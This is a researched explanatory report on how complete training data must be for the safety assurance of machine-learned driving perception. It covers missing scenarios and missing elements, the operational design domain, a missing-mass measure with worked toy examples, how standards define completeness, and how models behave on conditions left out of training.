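# Completeness of Training Data for Safety Assurance: Missing Scenarios and Missing Elements Within Covered Scenarios

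## Why does the completeness of training data matter for safety?

Machine learning produces software from examples. To build a program that recognises pedestrians, a developer collects many labelled pictures and runs an algorithm that adjusts a model until its answers match the labels, rather than writing rules for telling a person from a lamp post. Training data is complete to the degree that it contains everything the system's requirements and stated operating conditions call for. Completeness matters to safety engineers because the model learns its behaviour from the examples and may fail to handle whatever they leave out.

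Suppose a car's camera-based detector must find pedestrians and cyclists by day and by night, but its developer trains it only on pictures from daytime drives. Night driving is then a missing scenario, a kind of situation that the car will encounter but that the data don't include. If the developer then adds thousands of night pictures but none shows a cyclist, cyclists are a missing element within the night scenario. The developer can truthfully report that the data cover night driving, which makes the missing cyclists easy to overlook.

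Public driving data sets contain few examples of some conditions and objects that a vehicle may meet. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) reports that one large collection has 18,748 images of city streets at night, but 94 of parking lots, 20 of tunnels and 7 of gas stations. In the version of the nuScenes data set used in *See through the Dark* (2025), 84 of the 700 training scenes take place at night. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the data set, reports that the night scenes have very few objects and that bicycles are among the rarest categories. A newer collection, *DrivIng* (2026), also has fewer objects per frame at night than by day, and people in wheelchairs fall into one of its rarer classes. A data set can easily have only a handful of examples of a rare object in a rare condition, or none.

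### Training data in the place of a specification

Most such detectors are trained by supervised learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard description. A training set T consists of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as the roughly six million pixel values of a high-definition video frame, and each y is its label. An unknown function f links the two, so that y = f(x), and training looks for a function h that approximates f. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs of h are from the labels. The aim is for h to generalise, meaning that it also works on inputs outside T. But the loss adds up errors only over the examples in T. If T contains no night images, a model that fails on every night image can reach the same loss as one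 that works perfectly at night.

In ordinary safety software, engineers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then break them down into low-level requirements (LLR), which state how to do it, often as pseudo-code or formulae that can be coded directly. A learned component has no low-level requirements, so Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, treat the training data as "an abstract form of the LLR". Somebody therefore has to review the data as they would review requirements. Starting from the checks in DO-178C, the main guidance document for aircraft software, Banks and Ashmore derive nine areas in which a developer needs confidence. Among other things, the data should match the intent of the high-level requirements, be free of bias, be sufficient, and address both normal and abnormal conditions.

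Banks and Ashmore give the example of a fictional drone that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip. A neural network sorts readings from the drone's accelerometers, laser altimeter and airspeed sensor into four states: in the air, on approach, landing, and landed. The developer records real landings with a light aircraft and feeds them to a generator that produces many more. Banks and Ashmore judge whether the data are sufficient partly by quantity, but also by diversity. A team that could record only in certain weather has sparse data for other weather, and a generator that starts from a narrow sample can make the imbalance worse. If the developer knows where the data are sparse, the operator may have to restrict the drone's use until someone collects more.

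A year earlier, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) had taken a stricter position in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They examined ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which assumes that engineers specify each component completely and can check every refinement against its specification. They argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A rule such as "brake for any pedestrian in the lane" applies to an unlimited number of cases, including ones that nobody has photographed. A training set contains a finite number, so it is necessarily incomplete, and nothing guarantees that it is even representative. Successful training does not count as verification either, because it fits the model to what the set contains without addressing what the set omits. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the verification and testing methods in ISO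 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends them, and found that only about half remain usable without a specification, even if engineers can interpret the model's inner workings.

For perception, probably nobody can write the missing specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point to evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian". A rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall can help throw out some false detections, but many such rules together still do not define a pedestrian. Banks and Ashmore make the related point that machine learning is arguably the wrong tool for a safety application if engineers can detail the exact behaviour they want.

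Both positions accept that the data serve as a specification, and Salay and Czarnecki add that they do so badly. A developer can still write requirements for the data. Salay and colleagues propose this, using coverage (a measured share of a defined list of scenarios, values or combinations) as a substitute for completeness, which no data set can fully reach. Much of the later work on assurance has taken the same approach.

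### The terms of a completeness claim

In driving, the defined list comes from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system has to work, such as road types, weather, speeds and times of day. Published specifications for writing an ODD include the British PAS 1883 (2020) and the international ISO 34503 (2023), both of which *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites. A scenario is a kind of situation within the ODD, described at a stated level of detail, such as a pedestrian crossing at a junction at night. An element is any object, condition, attribute or measured value that can vary within a scenario, such as a wheelchair, heavy rain or a person half hidden behind a van.

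Claims about data are usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component.

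Developers also divide their data. They fit the model's parameters on the training data, use the validation data to compare versions and tune settings, and hold back the test data to estimate how the finished model will perform on new inputs. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) notes that machine-learning engineers use "validation" to mean a routine check during training, while software engineers use it to mean an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. AMLAS adds a further set, the verification data, which must be collected and managed independently of the model's development. This independence matters for finding gaps, because if the training, validation and test images all come from the same daytime drives, a high test score does not show how the model will perform at night.

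### Four properties of data

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to write data requirements under four headings and illustrates each one. The headings come from the survey by Ashmore and colleagues.

Relevance is how well the data match the environment and machine in which the model will work. Images for a car should be taken from roughly where its camera is mounted, which excludes aerial views of the road. Completeness is how well the data cover the measurable dimensions of the operating domain. If the car drives at all hours, its training data need samples from all times of day, in sunlight and under cloud, on rural roads lit by headlights and on city streets lit by lamps. Accuracy concerns measurements and labels. If a car must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, everyone who labels the images has to mark the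 same point on the body, and the guidance suggests the extremity closest to the roadway. Balance is how samples are distributed across classes and features. The guidance cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from men.

Ashmore and colleagues distinguish balance, which concerns the data set alone, from completeness, which concerns how the data set compares with the environment where the system will operate. An engineer can check class balance by counting labels, but checking completeness requires knowledge of that environment. Completeness also covers combinations of features. A set of animal pictures in which each species always appears against the same background is incomplete by their definition, even if it contains many pictures of every species and every background.

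The number of combinations that training data must cover grows quickly as more features vary. In a worked example about detecting stop signs, Paterson and colleagues list six features, each with three or four values: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how badly it is damaged. Their completeness rule requires samples of every viable combination. Even this modest table, for one kind of object, gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations before the impossible ones are removed. When the example's developers check their data, they find too few samples with heavy rain and add synthetic images to make up the shortfall.

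### Complete, representative and large

A data set is representative if the frequencies in it match those that the system will meet in operation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how this differs from completeness, using the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a German customer would see an accuracy of 90.7%. Both test sets were complete because they contained both kinds of animal, but neither was representative.

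A representative dataset can also be incomplete. Suppose that one driving image in 100,000 shows a wheelchair user at night. A perfectly random sample of 10,000 images is as representative as a sample of that size can be, but about nine times in ten it will contain no such image.

Wiesbrock holds that training data, like test data, need both properties. The argument is stronger for test data, which are used to estimate a rate. In training, a developer may have good reason to depart from natural frequencies. Salay and Czarnecki observe that even a representative set may contain too few safety-critical cases, because those tend to be rare. The balance requirement in the stop-sign example also departs from natural frequencies, since it demands equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, and signs do not occur in equal numbers on British roads.

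A large dataset can still miss whole scenarios, or elements within the scenarios it covers. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports interviews, held between April and June 2026, with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, most of them in automotive and other safety-critical work. One, who manages a product that analyses data from vehicle fleets, described a collection of 10,000 crashes that looked thorough. The most violent crashes destroy the car's recording hardware, so they never enter the data, however many records that hardware collects. The practitioner said these missing cases were the most important 10% of all crashes and made up 95% of the fatal ones.

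### The need for a written yardstick

Training data can only be complete relative to a defined set of inputs. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish the set of all inputs that a model can accept from the much smaller set that it may receive in its intended use. For a model that takes grey-scale images of 256 by 256 pixels, the first set includes every possible pattern of static, which a car will never encounter and no data set could cover. The second includes images taken with a fly on the lens. Images taken through a cracked lens belong to a third set, which contains inputs that arise from failures elsewhere in the system. Someone must define these sets in words before anyone can measure how well the data covers them. The same daytime images may be complete for a shuttle that runs only between nine and four in summer but badly incomplete for a taxi that runs all night. *Relating System Safety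 and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore calls for a well-defined and validated operational design domain (ODD) from which to sample the data.

The operational design domain (ODD) used to check a data set's completeness can also be incomplete. If the ODD never mentions wheelchairs, a data set without wheelchairs passes the check. Paterson and colleagues describe assuring that an ODD is complete as a subject of continuing research, and Ashmore and colleagues list measuring completeness against the operational domain among the field's open challenges.

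Practitioners report the same difficulty. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who develop or study learned components for critical systems. They recruited from five companies, in fields from telecommunications and car making to industrial cameras, and two interviewees were academics with industrial experience. The researchers coded the transcripts into 17 challenges in six groups. Six interviewees described a lack of requirements for data variety and of criteria for completeness. Four reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data, five found no suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used, and three said that the design domain itself was uncertain. One had been told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another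 asked how much of the data should be in darkness.

Ten people are too few to show how common the problem is, and the researchers relied on company contacts to suggest candidates. But a larger study of the Swedish car industry found much the same. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies in seven group sessions. They then presented their preliminary findings at a workshop of 25 people, where variation got the most votes among aspects of data quality, ahead of correctness. Yet nobody had a good way to measure variation. An interviewee in the session on data annotation asked how to tell whether a data set had enough variety among the children in it, as well as enough children.

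Developers cannot always start from a finished ODD when deciding what data to collect. According to Heyn and colleagues, companies in the group sessions did not fully know the ODD at the start and discovered it during development. A safety engineer described how the team keeps adding limitations to the function until the remaining hazardous triggers are acceptable, and those limitations become the ODD. A developer who finds no night images can therefore close the gap by collecting some or by removing night driving from the ODD. The second option is safe only if the car then stays off the road after dark.

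## What separates a missing scenario from a missing element?

A missing scenario, such as night driving, and a missing element, such as cyclists in night scenes, can be measured on the same scale, the missing mass. This is the probability that the next case encountered in operation is of a kind absent from the training data.

Let s be a scenario and e a combination of elements within it, such as a cyclist in heavy rain who is half hidden by a van. Let p(s) be the probability that the next case belongs to s, let p(e|s) be the probability that a case in s has the combination e, and let D be the training data. The missing mass M is then a sum of two parts:

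M = Σ p(s) + Σ p(s) p(e|s)

The first sum runs over the scenarios absent from D. The second runs over the combinations that D lacks within each scenario it contains. If every case belongs to exactly one scenario and has exactly one combination, the formula never counts a case twice.

The probabilities describe one deployment. Rain is far more common in Bergen than in Phoenix, so the same data set can have a different missing mass in each city. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) considers only situations that fall within both the ODD and the target operational domain, the environment where a system will actually work. The same restriction makes sense for completeness, since a car that never drives in snow doesn't need snow in its training data.

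The formula also uses a low threshold, since a single example is enough for a combination to count as present. If a developer required 50 examples instead, more combinations would count as missing.

### A toy case

Suppose a car meets only three scenarios: daytime streets (70% of cases), night streets (28%) and tunnels (2%). Each case contains one element, a road user who is a driver, pedestrian, cyclist or wheelchair user. Cyclists appear in 5% of cases on night streets, and wheelchair users appear in 0.1% of cases on both daytime and night streets. These numbers are invented. The training data contain drivers, pedestrians and cyclists on daytime streets, only drivers and pedestrians on night streets, and no tunnels.

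The first sum is 0.02, for the tunnels. In the second, night cyclists contribute 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.014, and wheelchair users contribute 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098. The missing mass is therefore 0.03498, so about one case in 29 is of a kind absent from the data.

Counting combinations gives a much lower figure. Three scenarios and four road users make 12 pairs, and the data contain five of them, or 42%, even though those five make up 96.5% of what the car meets. Some definitions of completeness count this way. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) points out that if a developer has to cover every combination of value ranges regardless of likelihood, knowing which conditions tend to occur together doesn't raise the score.

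Now suppose the developer drives through some tunnels but photographs only other drivers. If drivers make up 90% of tunnel cases, the first sum drops from 0.02 to zero, but the missing mass falls by only 0.018. The remaining 0.002 moves into the second sum, because tunnels are now a represented scenario with missing elements. This will happen nearly every time someone fills a missing scenario, since the first recordings rarely contain everything that can occur in it.

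The risk from a gap depends on its missing mass, how often the model gets the missing cases wrong, and how much harm each error does. The table multiplies the three for the original data, again with invented numbers.

| Gap | Probability | Error rate | Harm per error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | 0.02 | 10% | 1 | 0.002 |
| Cyclists at night | 0.014 | 40% | 50 | 0.28 |
| Wheelchair users | 0.00098 | 60% | 100 | 0.059 |

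Tunnels are the most likely of the three gaps, but they pose the least risk because the model in this example performs fairly well in them and its errors cause only needless braking. The car encounters a tunnel about 20 times as often as it encounters a wheelchair user outside one, but the wheelchair gap poses about 29 times as much risk as the tunnel gap.

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, write the total risk of an image classifier in a similar form. They divide the ODD into subgroups defined by conditions such as time of day, weather and distance to the pedestrian, then add up the expected loss in each subgroup weighted by its probability. They conclude that even small errors in improbable subgroups can raise the overall risk significantly. That seems too strong, because a subgroup that makes up one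 case in a thousand adds very little to the total unless its loss is enormous. Scarce training examples can raise the error rate in a rare subgroup, but the loss in their formula measures only how far a prediction is from its label. A rare subgroup will dominate the total only if the loss also includes the harm an error causes.

### Absent, unrecorded and unlabelled

So far, "missing" has meant that an element never appeared in front of the sensors, as when no cyclist rode past while the car was recording at night. But engineers also use "missing data" for things that did appear.

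A recording may fail while a cyclist rides past, for instance because the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) drops out for two seconds, leaving a gap in the data. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), uses "completeness" to mean the absence of such gaps. In its example, a pump logs five records, each of which should contain a time, a pump number, a temperature, a vibration level and a pressure. Three of the 25 values are empty, so the data set is 88% complete. The vibration column is missing one of its five values, so it is 80% complete.

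The log is meant for training a model that predicts pump failures, but all four of its temperatures lie between 45.2 and 47.0 °C. If an engineer recovers the three empty values, the completeness score rises to 100%, even if the log contains no readings from a pump that is about to fail.

Even empty values can be hard to count. *Data Quality Assessment* (2024) warns of hidden missing values, where a system has written "-99", "EMPTY" or some default instead of leaving the field blank. Errors can also conceal a gap by making an absent condition look present. The *Concept Paper* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which gives guidance on machine learning in aviation, calls a value an inlier if it falls within the ODD only because of a mistake in handling the data, such as a Fahrenheit temperature entered as Celsius. In a driving data set, a camera clock set to the wrong time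 zone could cause afternoon pictures to be counted as night ones.

Lastly, the camera may record the cyclist clearly, but nobody labels him. In a table of numbers, an example without a label is usually no use for training, so developers normally delete the row. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* (2022) therefore leaves the label out of its completeness ratio. Deletion can create a missing scenario. If annotators skip mostly dark and blurry cases, deleting everything they skipped removes those cases from the data. An image with several objects, however, stays in the training set as long as somebody has labelled the others. The unlabelled cyclist then counts as background, and training penalises the detector for finding him.

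Authors disagree about whether sensor and labelling problems count as completeness problems. In *Sufficiency of training data*, part of the University of York's assurance guidance, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson put sensor and labelling errors under accuracy instead. EASA similarly treats sensor noise and noisy labels as aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the data that extra examples don't remove. But ISO/IEC 5259-2, an international standard on data quality for machine learning, includes a measure of label completeness, so under that standard an unlabelled item is a completeness problem.

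The York classification is probably better for safety work, because the cases need very different repairs. An annotator can label an unlabelled cyclist at a desk, but if the data contains no cyclist, someone has to go out and record one or produce an artificial one. Only the absent cyclist belongs in the missing mass. A developer has to check for the other two cases before measuring it, because software that searches the labels for cyclists will report zero in all three.

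Sometimes a recording failure removes a whole scenario. A practitioner told Gopinath and colleagues about crashes that destroy a car's recording hardware. These crashes leave no records at all, rather than records with empty fields. Experiments on missing data often delete values at random, so the chance of losing a value doesn't depend on the value itself. The records of these crashes, however, are lost because the crashes were violent.

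### Missing combinations

In the toy case, wheelchair users and night cyclists are both missing elements. Wheelchair users appear nowhere in the data, but cyclists appear by day and other road users appear on streets at night, so only the combination of cyclists and night is missing.

The difference affects which check will reveal the gap. If the data has no wheelchair users, anyone who counts the examples of each road user on a list will notice. If the data has plenty of cyclists and plenty of night scenes but no cyclists at night, separate counts of road users and lighting conditions won't reveal the gap. It shows up only in a table of road users against lighting conditions, where the cell for cyclists at night is empty.

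EASA's terms "edge case" and "corner case" are easy to confuse with a missing combination. An edge case has a rare value on one parameter of the ODD, and a corner case has rare values on at least two at once, such as a wheelchair user in thick fog. A missing combination need not involve anything rare. Cyclists are common, night is common, and cyclists at night are common enough, so a developer who looks only for corner cases could miss their absence from the data.

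Training data can also include an element but show it in too few ways. Moustafa and colleagues split the joint distribution of images, labels and subgroups into three factors. The first is the probability of each subgroup, where a zero in the training data corresponds roughly to a missing scenario. The second is the probability of each class of object within a subgroup, where a zero would be the missing night cyclist. The third is the distribution of images for a given class in a given subgroup. For example, the data may contain hundreds of night cyclists who are all riding away from the camera under a street lamp. The formula for M counts that gap only if someone listed viewing angle and street lighting among the elements, and otherwise treats the night cyclists as present.

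### Where a scenario ends and an element begins

One objection to this distinction is that it depends on how finely someone chooses to describe scenarios, rather than on anything about the road. "Cyclist at night in rain" could be a single scenario, or a night scenario with two elements, the cyclist and the rain.

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) introduced the standard terms that automated driving engineers use for how detailed a scenario is. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a cyclist crosses a junction at night in rain". A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and their ranges, such as a car speed of 20 to 50 km/h, a cyclist speed of 5 to 30 km/h and rainfall of 1 to 10 mm per hour. A concrete scenario has one value from each range, such as 34 km/h, 12 km/h and 2 mm per hour. If the ranges are continuous,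 one logical scenario yields infinitely many concrete ones.

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) semi-formally treats a logical scenario L as a space and the concrete scenarios derived from it as instances. In these terms, L is missing if the data contain no instance of it. If the data contain some instances, the missing elements are the regions of L without any.

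The first sum is of little use when scenarios are defined too broadly or too narrowly. If the developer counts scenarios at the functional level and writes only one, "driving", then no scenario is missing, every gap is a missing element, and the first sum is zero. At the concrete level, the next cyclist will ride at a speed that no training example matches to the last decimal place, so practically every case the car meets is a missing scenario and the first sum is close to one.

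The term "concrete" isn't fully settled either. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates scenarios that are concrete at the level of attributes from those that are concrete at the level of trajectories. Two recordings could agree on every listed speed and distance and still differ in the cyclist's path. Still photographs raise a further problem, because *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) follows a definition in which a scenario develops over at least two scenes. A scene is the state of the surroundings at one moment, so under this definition an unordered set of photographs contains scenes but no scenarios, and it cannot show a cyclist coming out from behind a van. This report uses "scenario" more loosely to mean a kind of situation, so a photograph can count as an example of one.

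A layered model of the surroundings at least gives each condition a fixed place. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) uses one with six layers:

1. the road network and traffic guidance, such as signs
2. roadside structures
3. temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks
4. dynamic objects
5. environmental conditions
6. digital information

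The junction belongs to layer 1, the cyclist to layer 4, and the rain and darkness to layer 5. One developer might define scenarios by road and environment, so that "junction, night, rain" is the scenario and the cyclist is an element. Another might define them by road and moving objects, as people tend to when they think in manoeuvres, so that "cyclist crosses junction" is the scenario and night and rain are elements. Both definitions fit the model, so two developers with identical images can classify the same gap differently, one as a missing scenario and the other as a missing element.

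How a scenario is defined can change whether a gap counts as a missing scenario or a missing element, but not how much the gap contributes to the total. Suppose the developer in the toy case now collects cyclists on dry nights, so that cyclists on rainy nights are still missing. It rains in 20% of night cases, and 3% of those contain a cyclist, which gives the gap a probability of 0.28 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.00168. If the scenario is "night", the gap is a missing combination of rain and cyclist, and it falls in the second sum. If the scenario is "night in rain", only the cyclist is missing, and the gap stays in the second sum. If the scenario is "cyclist at night in rain", the whole scenario is missing, and the gap moves to the first sum, where it still contributes 0.00168.

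In general, moving a condition from e to s does not change M, the probability that no training example shares the full description (s, e) of the next case, because the full description stays the same. Adding detail to the description, either by adding a condition or by dividing a range into narrower bands, can raise M but cannot lower it, because two cases with different descriptions before the change still have different descriptions after it.

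So a developer can also lower M without collecting new images, by describing the world more coarsely. If rain, snow and fog are all labelled "bad weather", a thousand pictures of rain make snow count as covered. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, which groups parameters to keep the number of combinations manageable, warns that the grouping must not mask distinctions that matter for safety. The same warning applies to any figure for missing mass, which a reader can't interpret without seeing the list of conditions used to calculate it.

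Even if the line between scenario and element is a matter of convention, it is worth keeping, mainly because the two gaps call for different work wherever the line is drawn. To find a missing scenario, a developer looks at whole recordings and checks when, where and in what weather they were made, which the drive logs often show. Finding a missing element requires looking inside the recordings, at the objects in them and at what occurs together.

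The two gaps also need different fixes. Developers can address missing night images by recording after dark or by restricting the ODD to daytime. Neither approach works as well for missing wheelchair users, because more recording may not capture any and the operator cannot control who else uses the road.

Conditions that an operator can know and control before a trip, such as the route and the hour, are best treated as part of the scenario, and whatever may turn up once the car is moving is best treated as an element. Rain is hard to classify because the operator can keep the car in the garage when rain is forecast, but a shower can also start mid-trip. Any convention will leave some cases unclear. Having a perfect one matters less than writing one down before counting anything and not changing it afterwards.

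### Gaps in the description

All of this assumes that somebody has listed the right conditions. Suppose an ODD specifies the time of day, the type of road, and rain, snow and fog. One afternoon the car drives into smoke from a wildfire. The time and road type are within the ODD, and there is no rain, snow or fog, so the case is classified as a dry daytime drive. The data contain thousands of those, so M counts the case as covered.

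The data may well lack smoke, but the more basic problem is that the ODD definition doesn't mention it. EASA says epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of knowledge, arises where the training data have not adequately covered the whole ODD, or where the ODD definition itself "needs to be refined or completed". Collecting more data directly addresses the first fault. It may also help with the second if the new recordings happen to include smoke, but the developer would have no reason to look for smoke and no way of knowing when there was enough of it.

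EASA calls this kind of data a novelty. It lies within the ODD as described by the existing parameters, but would lie outside if the ODD were correctly described with at least one more parameter. An outlier lies outside the range of a parameter already listed. A monitor that checks each listed parameter against its range can detect an outlier but will miss the smoke.

If the developer now adds smoke to the ODD and finds no smoky images, M goes up. The car's safety hasn't changed, but M now includes a gap it previously left out. Since extra detail never lowers M, any calculated value is best read as a lower bound on what a fuller description would give, even if its probabilities are exactly right.

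*6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) adapted a model from PEGASUS, a German project on highway automation, for use in cities. This required adding a concept for roadside structures, more types of moving object and the states of traffic lights. A team that used the highway description unchanged in a city could have collected data for every item in it and still had no images of red lights.

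Recorded data can, to some extent, reveal gaps in the catalogue of scenario categories used to describe them. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is the share of the ODD that the recorded driving covers, and a low score indicates missing data. The second is the share of the recorded driving that the catalogue covers. A low score here means that the catalogue is incomplete, because the cars recorded things for which it has no category.

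The second measure cannot reveal what no car has recorded, and it depends on how people describe the recordings. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) objects that experts choose de Gelder's tags in advance, so a completeness estimate built on those tags cannot detect an unknown scenario that lies outside them. If there is a tag for "clear" but none for "smoke", somebody will probably tag the smoky drive as clear.

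Moustafa and colleagues likewise want to separate gaps that come from insufficient knowledge of the ODD from gaps in the data, but their example of the former is "underrepresented scenarios", which a developer may already know about. Asking whether the condition is on the list separates the two more clearly. The developer can count examples of a listed condition, but someone has to notice an unlisted one before anyone can count its examples.

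### What the standards mean by completeness

Between them, the documents use "completeness" for nearly all of these gaps, and no two seem to draw the boundary in the same place. NATO's glossary entry *data completeness* reproduces the broadest definition, which comes from ISO 8000-2, a data quality vocabulary. Under that definition, a data set is complete if its content is "all that is necessary for an intended purpose", which would be hard to dispute but also hard to test.

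EASA considers a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the entire space of the operational design domain (ODD), and the developer defines what is sufficient in its own data quality requirements. EASA treats representativeness as a separate property. The York guidance is similar, but its definition of completeness includes suitable distributions of features as well as suitable combinations, so it covers part of what EASA calls representativeness.

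*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies EASA's separate objectives to simulated near-collisions between aircraft, and checks representativeness before completeness. The order matters because if the data fails the first check, the developer adds more, which changes which combinations are present and would invalidate any earlier completeness check.

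ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, uses "completeness" in two senses. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specification calls for all required data elements, including metadata, to be populated, and for the data to cover the input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible perturbations. The paper's examples of incomplete data are a set with few images of obstacles at close range and a set with no night images for a car that drives at night. "Data element" here means an item in the data set, rather than something in a scene, such as a cyclist or a rain shower. A developer could check the first requirement with a database query, but the second raises all the difficulties about scenarios and descriptions.

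ISO/IEC 5259-2 comes from the study of databases. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), defines an empty data item as one whose value is null, and lists representativeness, diversity and balance separately from completeness. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) set out to implement its measures, and those of the older ISO/IEC 25024, in software. They list nine completeness measures across the two standards. Six of these need only the data themselves, because a program just counts what is empty by single value, feature (a column), record (a row) or label. Such measures can't detect a missing scenario, because a drive that never took place has no row in the table to be counted as empty.

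One measure in ISO/IEC 5259-2, value occurrence completeness, comes closer. It compares how often each value occurs with how often it should, so it needs reference data. If cyclists should appear 50 times but appear only twice, the score falls. Jung and colleagues tested the measure on a benchmark table of 1,000 rows, using four fifths of the rows as the reference and damaging the rest in six ways. It responded to all six kinds of damage, including typing errors and wrong units, while the other completeness measures responded only to missing values.

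Because the measure is that broad, a low score doesn't identify what is wrong. Even the undamaged table scored only 0.839, because the frequencies of values differed naturally between parts of the table. The reference came from the same table as the data under test, so a value absent from both would have gone unnoticed. Similarly, a fleet that drives only by day would be a poor reference for finding missing night images. The measure also checks one column at a time, so it would miss the absence of cyclists at night if the data had plenty of cyclists by day.

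ETSI limits completeness to whether values are present, and has separate metrics for coverage, label quality and representation bias. The table shows which category each gap would fall under in each document.

| Document | Night images absent | Sensor value empty | Cyclist unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| York guidance | Completeness | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| ISO/PAS 8800, as Abbaspour and colleagues report it | Completeness | Completeness | Not specified in their definition |
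| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Value occurrence completeness, given suitable reference data | Completeness | Label completeness |
| ETSI | Outside completeness | Completeness | Label quality |

Some of these placements are open to interpretation. The York guidance doesn't mention empty fields, but it puts measurement problems in general under accuracy. Label completeness might also miss the cyclist. The software by Jung and colleagues measures it by counting empty label cells, and the cell for a picture with a labelled pedestrian and an unlabelled cyclist isn't empty.

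A dataset containing only daytime images can score 100% for completeness on ETSI's formula, so anyone who reads that figure in a data report needs to know which measure produced it.

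## How do trained models behave when a scenario or an element is missing?

A model can sometimes handle a case that is missing from its training data. A detector trained only on daytime images of cyclists may still recognise one at night, because a bicycle has the same shape in the dark. To find out how often this happens, researchers train a model on data with something deliberately left out, then test it on what they left out. The model may lose almost none of its accuracy or nearly all of it, depending heavily on what else the training data contain.

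### Outputs where there are no examples

Training loss counts errors only on the training examples, so it doesn't directly constrain a model's output on other inputs. In *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, Gu and Easwaran (2019) trained a neural network to learn a sine curve from 40 points with x between 0 and 5, ten with x between 10 and 15, and none in between. The network follows the curve more closely where it had 40 points than where it had ten. In the gap, its predictions are far off, even though it had data on both sides.

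Models often give wrong answers of this kind with high confidence. In Gu and Easwaran's other example, a classifier uses readings from a robot's front and left sensors to predict whether the robot is turning sharply right. The training samples cover a small part of the possible readings. The classifier labels nearly all the training samples correctly but only 66% of the test samples, and its confidence is very high even in regions with no training samples.

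Many classifiers compute a score s that is zero on the boundary between two classes and grows with distance from it. They convert this score into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 3 gives 95% and a score of 6 gives 99.8%. An input that lies twice as far from the boundary as any training example therefore gets a higher probability than all of them, although the developer has less evidence about it. Gu and Easwaran add that where there are few or no samples, even the position of the boundary may depend entirely on assumptions built into the model. A developer can't rely on the model's confidence to identify unfamiliar inputs, and may need a separate monitor.

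### Nights, cities and towns left out of training

A robot with two sensor readings is an extreme case. Camera images from an unfamiliar scenario still share many features with familiar ones, such as kerbs, lane markings and car outlines, so a model may apply part of what it has learned.

In 2018, Beery, Van Horn and Perona reported in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that wildlife classifiers made many more errors on photographs from camera locations absent from the training data. In their best-known example, a classifier can miss a cow on a beach because cows usually stand in grass. More recent driving studies change one condition at a time.

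In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained driving policies in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from real recordings. They trained most of the policies on a single setting, a rural road on a dry summer day with other cars. They then changed the scene, season, weather, time of day or type of road user, and counted how many test drives did not end early, for example because the car left the road. Averaged over their models, switching from day to night reduced success by 31%, as did switching from rural to urban roads. Light rain reduced it by only 7%.

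Individual models differed widely from those averages. With one condition changed, a transformer trained from scratch fell from 100% to 63%, while an ordinary convolutional network fell to 41%. Each test drive lasted less than seven seconds (200 simulation steps at 30 frames per second), so success over a whole journey would presumably be much lower.

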